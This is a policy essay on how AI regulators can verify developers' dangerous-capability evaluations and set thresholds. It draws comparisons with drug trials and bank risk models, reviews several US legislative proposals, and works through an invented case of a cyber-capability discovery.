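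Fixing the main endpoint in advance seems to affect trial results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when researchers rarely registered their main endpoint in advance, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Treatments may also have become harder to improve, so registration may not explain the whole change.

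#### What sponsorship still changes

These rules have not removed the effect of sponsorship. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

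The usual measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. Company-funded studies were as good as the others on most of them, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Part of the explanation may be that companies choose to test drugs that are likely to work. But a sponsor can also design a well-run trial to favor its drug, for example by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival. An AI developer could similarly choose a baseline that helps produce the result it wants.

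Sponsors also influence what the public sees. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

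Sponsors had to submit all 74 trials to the FDA, so its decisions rested on much better evidence than doctors had. An AI regulator with a similar right to see every test result would be less exposed to selective reporting, even if developers kept some results from the public.

#### When finding nothing helps the company

Drug companies and AI developers want opposite results from their main tests. A drug company has to show that its drug has an effect. If it runs a careless or very small trial, it will probably miss a real benefit and lose the chance to sell the drug, so it has a strong reason to test well. An AI developer usually benefits when a dangerous-capability test finds nothing, and a careless test is more likely to find nothing.

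Drug trials can also miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 300 people has a 74% chance of seriously harming none of them (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). With 3,000 people, the chance falls to 5%. A regulator therefore needs to know how many people took the drug before treating "we saw no harm" as good news.

Drug regulators have a stricter method for claims that one treatment is no worse than another. The sponsor must state in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the confidence interval rules out a difference that large. This standard would be demanding for AI. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the confidence interval included the possibility that AI made success 2.6 times as likely. If a regulator had decided beforehand that a doubling would be too dangerous, the trial could not have shown that the models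 were below that level.

### Defaults, deaths and disasters that have not happened

Banks and drug regulators can compare predictions with outcomes that everyone agrees on. If a bank estimates that each of its 10,000 borrowers has a 0.4% chance of defaulting this year, it should expect about 40 defaults. In an earlier version of their study, Behn and colleagues found that banks underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. At the low end of that range, 90 borrowers would default instead of 40. A recession can make many borrowers default at once, but if defaults exceeded the estimate by this much year after year, a supervisor would know that the model was wrong.

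Suppose an AI developer estimates that its models have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If that is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.9%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 99%. A regulator would therefore learn almost nothing about which risk figure was right from ten years without a catastrophe.

A capability evaluation is a proxy for harm that nobody can observe. Medicine also uses proxies, and they sometimes fail badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors encainide and flecainide because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which doctors had linked to sudden death. In a large randomised trial, the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Researchers discovered the mistake by counting deaths, but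 nobody can check a test of weapons-related capabilities that way.

Test results are easier to check against real harm when the harm is common. Criminals launch cyberattacks on companies every day, so a regulator could check whether models that do well on cyber tests are later used in a larger number of successful attacks. The data would be incomplete but far better than the data available for biological weapons, so a regulator could reasonably trust a cyber threshold more than a biological one.

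AI also changes faster than the products in these industries. A German bank had to use a risk model for three years before its supervisor would approve it, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven months after announcing Mythos Preview. Drug trials can take years because the drug stays the same throughout, but an AI developer may have replaced its model by the time a careful study ends.

AI developers' measurements might be more honest than banks' because developers gain from understatement in fewer cases. Every reduction in a bank's risk estimate saves it some capital, so it gains from understating all its estimates. A developer gains only if understating a model's capabilities moves the model from above a threshold to below it. If a model is far below the threshold, the developer loses nothing by reporting honestly. The pressure to understate is greatest for models close to the threshold,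 which are also the hardest to measure.

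## How can a regulator use developers' measurements and keep control of the threshold?

When a model is close to a threshold, a regulator has good reason to distrust the developer's conclusion, but it may have no evidence except the developer's. It can ask for the developer's data and draw its own conclusion. Several rules would help it do this, though each has drawbacks.

### Raw results and stated assumptions

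The regulator could require the developer to report every test run, including abandoned ones, along with the model version, tools and computing budget used in each. The regulator could then see, for example, whether the developer had repeated only the tests whose results it disliked.

Raw results don't show why a developer thinks they are evidence that a model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes that developers be required to publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications.

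A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends especially on three assumptions. The testers must have thought of every route to harm, a model that fails the test task must also be unable to do the real one, and the testers must have brought out the model's full ability. For example, a model that fails a test of finding flaws in a company's software might still be dangerous if an attacker could get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

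Developers also look for warning signs, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the warning sign appears early enough. If a developer tests its models each time training compute quadruples, and the dangerous ability appears one doubling after the warning sign, the developer may discover both in the same test. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet predict how large the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

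They would halt development if a developer's justifications were inadequate, but they admit that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well. Applied strictly, their rule might stop most frontier development regardless of the test results. A regulator could adopt a milder rule that a developer can't use the test to avoid extra duties unless it can justify the assumptions. Even that requires staff who can recognise a bad justification, as well as secure storage for records that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal.

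### Tests that the regulator owns

If the regulator writes its own tests and keeps them unpublished, developers can't train on the tasks or adjust their difficulty. But if the regulator runs the tests on a developer's servers, the developer may see the tasks in the logs. The regulator therefore needs secure computers of its own. Developers may resist sending a model there, since someone could steal its weights.

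In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that evaluations take comparatively little computing power. The larger costs are classified computing facilities and expert staff, whom AI companies also want to hire. An early House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for the federal testing centre.

Outsiders can't check a hidden test, a complaint also made about the NSA's classified benchmark. As a partial remedy, the regulator could retire a fifth of the test's tasks each year and publish them so that other researchers could look for faults. It could also compare a new model's scores on the published and hidden tasks. If the model solved 80% of the published tasks but only 50% of equally hard hidden ones, its developer would probably have trained it on the published ones, perhaps by accident.

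### Independent repeats

The regulator can have someone other than the developer repeat the most important measurements, especially those with results just below a threshold. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, proposes starting with government examiners alone. Once there were enough accredited private evaluators for a given type of risk, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. Eventually two private evaluators would do most of this work, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between two examiners' findings would trigger a review.

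Suppose the developer's chosen evaluator misses 40% of threshold crossings and the assigned evaluator misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 8% of crossings. But if both use tools that the developer recommended, and those tools keep the model from showing its full capability, they will tend to miss the same crossings. The assigned evaluator should therefore try its own tools before it sees the developer's.

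Rival developers have the skill to spot weak elicitation, but few companies would let a competitor use an unreleased model. A rival can still check the test itself by running it on its own model. If that model has already carried out the kind of attack being tested and still fails, the test is probably too hard. This check would not detect weak elicitation when the test is sound.

Repeating measurements also takes time. If each evaluator needs the 20 working days that the AEF-1 standard mentions, reviewing a disagreement between them could delay a release by weeks, even if the developer's first result was right.

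### Making doubt count against the developer

The regulator also has to decide whether an inconclusive test counts for or against the developer. Suppose extra duties begin when a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a simulated attack. If a model succeeds in 4 of 40 attempts, its measured success rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%, so the true rate could be above the threshold. If inconclusive tests count against the developer, this result doesn't exempt the model from the extra duties. If the model succeeds in 40 of 400 attempts, the interval narrows to about 7% to 13%, and the model is exempt.

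A small, vague test doesn't help the developer, so the developer has a reason to test more. The same is true under the EU's presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP.

The rule will sometimes catch harmless models. In a test of 40 attempts, a model counts as below the 20% threshold only if it succeeds no more than twice, and a model with a true success rate of only 5% would succeed three or more times in about a third of such tests. A developer can easily reduce this error on a computer-marked test by making more attempts, but it can't easily recruit ten times as many people for an uplift study.

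More attempts don't make up for poor tools, so the regulator needs a separate allowance for weak elicitation, as in the example of the model that solved 45 of 100 tasks.

### A floor under the duties

A regulator can set a floor that limits how far a developer's own result reduces its duties, as the output floor limits how far a bank's own models reduce its capital requirement. AI regulators have no standard calculation to compare with a developer's figure, but they could set minimum duties instead. Every company that trains frontier models might have to secure its weights, report incidents and admit government testers, whatever its own tests found. Only its other duties would depend on whether a model was determined to have crossed the threshold.

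Understating a model's abilities would then save less money. In the earlier example, a $1.2 billion fine deterred a developer from understating them to save $300 million only if the chance of detection exceeded 25%. If the developer had to spend $200 million of that anyway, it would save only $100 million, and a chance of detection just above 8% would be enough to deter it.

If the floor were very high, companies with harmless models would pay for protections they didn't need. They would also gain less by showing that their models were safe, so they might spend less on testing. It makes sense to put cheap, generally useful duties in the floor and let the expensive ones depend on the evidence.

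### Revising thresholds on a schedule

Thresholds become outdated, but a regulator that changes them on request will get most requests when a company has a new model close to the limit. A fixed schedule keeps the timing of revisions independent of any particular release. If Google DeepMind had revised its cyber threshold on a date announced a year earlier, outsiders would have had less reason to ask why the change came two months before Gemini 3 Pro.

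ARI would review the federal standards on a fixed cycle and never let the public's margin of safety fall. Technical requirements could loosen only if advances in safety kept the public equally well protected. This would stop standards from gradually weakening. But someone would have to judge what "equally well" means, and officials might find it hard to relax a standard that was too strict from the start.

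A regulator that publishes its reasons for changing a threshold will find it harder to make the change as a favour to a developer. Khan warns that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. US agencies that make binding rules normally have to publish a draft, take comments and explain their decision. A dangerous model may appear before this process ends.

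For such cases, ARI proposes emergency orders that take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. A test score alone might not meet that standard, because it shows what a model could do, not that anyone is about to use it to cause harm.

### Who decides in the main proposals

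OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on which Khan comments under the same title, would make government evaluation mandatory for the most capable models. The federal testing centre, then called CAISI, would evaluate them before public release once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper.

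Khan replies that a mandatory evaluation without the power to stop a release is closer to advice, and that the deadline weakens the system most when the centre is busy. If the centre can finish four evaluations a month and six models arrive, two could be released unevaluated, and developers might learn to submit models at busy times. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. Bad publicity and liability would still put pressure on developers. Khan considers this workable for most of the framework, but publicity and liability can't undo a catastrophe.

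OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. Khan points out that if Congress did this before the centre had working tests, the operative parts of laws such as SB 53 could disappear before anything replaced them.

ARI's principle is that "input is different from authorship". Under its blueprint, developers would still write safety frameworks, with thresholds for their own models, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and judge whether each one was adequate. Private evaluators could check whether a developer followed its framework, but the government could never delegate the judgement of adequacy. The blueprint also covers models that a company uses only internally, whereas OpenAI's mandatory evaluation applies only before public release and could miss a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

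In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy focus more on funding. They were responding to Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who in July 2026 proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers. They would separate three functions. Defining "safe" and "tested" would involve no industry money, AI companies would pay for shared testing software, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Each company would commit to several years of funding and access to its models in a single agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

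Companies could still have some influence even if the money were separated. Nguyen and colleagues would let them lend technical staff to build the shared software. A default setting in that software, such as a one-hour limit on each attempt, could lower every model's score without any change to the specification. Nguyen and colleagues also want the new body to state that its early results deserve only provisional confidence. A regulator would have to decide how to treat a provisional result near a threshold, which is easier if the law already requires doubt to count against the developer.

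| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The federal centre writes testing methods with developers' help; developers write their own frameworks | The federal centre before release; certified private assessors periodically | The developer decides |
| ARI | A federal regulator sets minimum standards; developers write frameworks that must meet them | The government, later with accredited private evaluators | The government, subject to review by a court |
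| Council on Foreign Relations article | A body without industry funding | Independent public-interest institutions | Left open |

Experts seem to dislike giving either companies or governments sole control of thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was −1.43 for letting AI companies alone set thresholds, −0.42 for letting governments alone set them, and 1.08 for panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people. The experts rated accredited third parties (1.28) above state bodies (0.89) and the companies (0.79) for verifying whether a system had crossed a threshold.

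The survey is now two years old, and it didn't cover whether thresholds were a good tool. A panel also needs a way to settle disagreements. If all its members must agree, a developer's representative can block a strict threshold, and if they vote, whoever appoints them has most of the control. ARI avoids this problem by consulting widely and letting the regulator decide, but that is close to the government-only arrangement the experts mildly rejected.

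### One case from discovery to revision

In this invented case, a law combines the rules above. A developer, Alder, is testing an unreleased model on a simulated factory. The model gets from the office computers into the machine controls, which no earlier model has done. No existing threshold covers this ability.

Alder must notify the regulator within four business days. ARI proposes this deadline for reporting major changes in the automation of AI research, and the invented law extends it to new cyber abilities. The executive responsible for Alder's safety framework sends the notice. Alder could otherwise delay the notice by calling the result a fluke and investigating further, so the law counts the four days from the first success, even if the company hasn't yet decided what the success means. The law also protects employees who report a success themselves. From the day of the notice,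 Alder must keep the model off the open internet.

Next, Alder hands over its data. It made 40 attempts with a limit of one hour each, and 3 succeeded. It states its assumptions, including that an hour is long enough, and gives the regulator's testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Alder could omit an embarrassing batch of runs, so the testers compare the list of runs with Alder's computing records. It could also supply a slightly weaker version of the model, so they check that their version does as well on ordinary tasks as the one Alder's staff use.

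The regulator's testers and an outside evaluator assigned by the regulator then repeat the test. Nobody foresaw this ability, so the regulator has no hidden test ready. Its testers change the layout and security flaws of Alder's simulated factory and allow eight hours for each attempt. They record 11 successes in 40 attempts, but the evaluator records only 6 in 40. A review of both teams' work shows that the evaluator used software recommended by Alder, which ended each attempt after a fixed number of steps. Without that limit, the evaluator records 10 successes in 40. Alder may have recommended the software in good faith, but the step limit would have lowered the result if the review had missed it.

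Meanwhile, a separate team at the regulator sets a temporary threshold without seeing the new scores, so it can't fit the threshold to this model. It asks factory operators how well they protect their machines and asks intelligence agencies about possible attackers. Alder proposes a success rate of 50%, arguing that real factories are harder to attack than simulated ones. The team chooses 20%, because an attacker with five independent attempts would then have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67). At 50%, the chance would be 97%. Alder knows more about the ability than anyone else, so it could still persuade the team with an argument that nobody there can check.

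Three officials who took no part in the testing decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Together, the two teams recorded 21 successes in 80 attempts, or 26%, with a confidence interval from about 17% to 37%. The model would be clear only if the whole interval were below 20%, so the officials find that it has crossed the threshold. Alder must restrict access to the model and strengthen its security. Alder could retrain the model to do worse on the test and submit it as a new one, so the testers must examine any new version with the same effort.

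Alder appeals to a court, and its duties stay in force during the appeal. Its engineers show that 3 of the regulator's 11 successes depended on a fault in the simulation that no real factory has. The result falls to 18 in 80, or 22.5%, with an interval from about 14% to 33%. The court corrects the record but upholds the determination, because the interval still includes 20%. The appeal has caught a real mistake, but it also shows Alder's advantage, since a company with enough engineers can look for every error that makes its model seem dangerous and ignore those that make it seem safe. The regulator's own experts should check for both kinds of error.

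The temporary threshold expires after six months, and the regulator must publish a draft of the permanent one for comment. By then Alder has a stronger model and says 20% is out of date. Factory operators report that new defences have halved the chance that such an attack works in a real plant, so the regulator could raise the threshold somewhat without exposing the public to more danger. It publishes its calculation and says how both of Alder's models would fare under the old and new thresholds.

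### Using compute or company size instead

A regulator could avoid most of this procedure by attaching duties to something easier to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give a strong reason to do so in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has an incentive not to look for one. Alder would have had no new duties if its engineers had never tried the simulated factory.

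Ball and Ramakrishnan would write the law to cover companies rather than individual models. Their sample text applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Banks and insurers already face rules that depend on the size of the firm, partly because their products change too quickly for lawmakers to regulate each one. A law that covers the company can also address dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee sabotaging a safety system.

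They are more critical of compute thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. Compute was a better guide when developers improved their models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could then track scarce resources such as chips and energy, and roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

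Even a compute threshold relies on the developer's figures. Suppose a final training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations, and the developer used another 1.5 × 10^25 on a discarded version and 1 × 10^25 on generating training data. The total, 1.05 × 10^26, exceeds a threshold of 10^26, but the final run alone does not. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a rule that leaves out discarded versions and repeated computations. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that different American states might answer these accounting questions differently, so a model could count as frontier in one state but not in another.

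Many people who accept compute thresholds want them only as a first filter. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* supports using compute to trigger closer scrutiny, but not as the main test. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system is too dangerous (1.20). Respondents from companies slightly disagreed even with using it to choose systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents agreed (0.79).

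A threshold based on company size has its own weaknesses. A developer might split its spending among several legal entities, though Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. Dangerous abilities could also spread to companies below the threshold. If a company could match last year's most dangerous model for $200 million, a law with a $1 billion threshold would not cover that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good solution for models behind the frontier.

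Some proposals combine measures. ARI would cover developers that have both started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. WLRN reported that the July version of the FRONTIER Act based its audits on companies' revenue and resources. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have needed continuing assessment by licensed verifiers. The newsletter still raised the concern that there would be too few verifiers, and that waiting for one could hold back new companies.

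These measures help decide which companies a law covers, but they don't show which of a company's models need stronger safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that someone will still have to detect and measure new abilities, and suggest that large developers regularly disclose whether they have found any. If a disclosure led to expensive duties, developers would again have a reason not to look for new abilities. A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring every large developer to run the same tests, and by treating a missing result as if the model had crossed the threshold.

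A regulator could also limit the inputs to AI development. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit both inputs and the growth of capabilities. A limit on computing power would not require a capability test, but it would restrict harmless research as much as dangerous research.

### When the regulator needs the developers' experts

Compute thresholds go out of date, so the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants the federal testing centre to write a capability-based definition of frontier models and update it over time, in consultation with the private sector. This raises a problem that remains even when a public body has full formal control.

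Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Officials who depend on companies to explain a technology may gradually adopt the companies' view of which dangers are realistic and which tests are fair, even without bribes or threats. In the Alder case, public officials made every decision after the first notice, but they built their test from Alder's simulation, and their outside evaluator relied on Alder's software until somebody noticed the mistake.

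Khan thinks that influence over measurement could last longer than influence over the law, and calls a neutral law that relies on industry-written benchmarks "in effect, an industry regime". OpenAI's blueprint would have the federal centre write the methods for measuring how far AI is speeding up its own development, but it would do so together with AI companies, which would also supply the measurements.

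Khan accepts that the centre needs the companies' expertise but would control how it enters the centre's work. Khan says the centre should publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. Developers should give the regulator an unredacted copy of each public safety report. Khan adds that because the United States has only about five frontier developers, the government could test their models itself. This might be quicker than building a private industry of evaluators, and easier to keep independent.

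Publishing a method helps only if people outside the industry can find its faults. Suppose a regulator receives 30 technical comments on a draft test, and 25 come from developers or researchers they fund. Agreement among the 25 could look like a scientific consensus. Before taking comments, the regulator could pay university researchers to try to break the test. It could also use disagreements between developers. For example, OpenAI proposed an evaluator that couldn't block a release, and eight days later Anthropic proposed tests that would let the government block or reverse one. But developers are unlikely to disagree about a weak test that saves all of them money.

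Hiring is harder to fix. OpenAI recommends faster recruitment, competitive pay and temporary government posts for experienced AI researchers. Khan considers hiring from the leading companies almost unavoidable, and criticises the blueprint for leaving out rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. An engineer who spends two years at the regulator and hopes to return to a developer has a reason to avoid antagonising developers. A long waiting period would reduce that pressure but also deter some of the few people who can do the work. Nguyen and colleagues would try to enlarge that group with stable careers in evaluation and scholarships for people who agree to work in public service, though the first graduates would be several years away.

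ARI proposes that government examiners keep running some of the tests for every type of risk, even if private evaluators could run them all. This costs more than reading other people's reports, but officials who regularly run tests are more likely to notice when a developer's expert wrongly tells them that an hour is long enough for a test.
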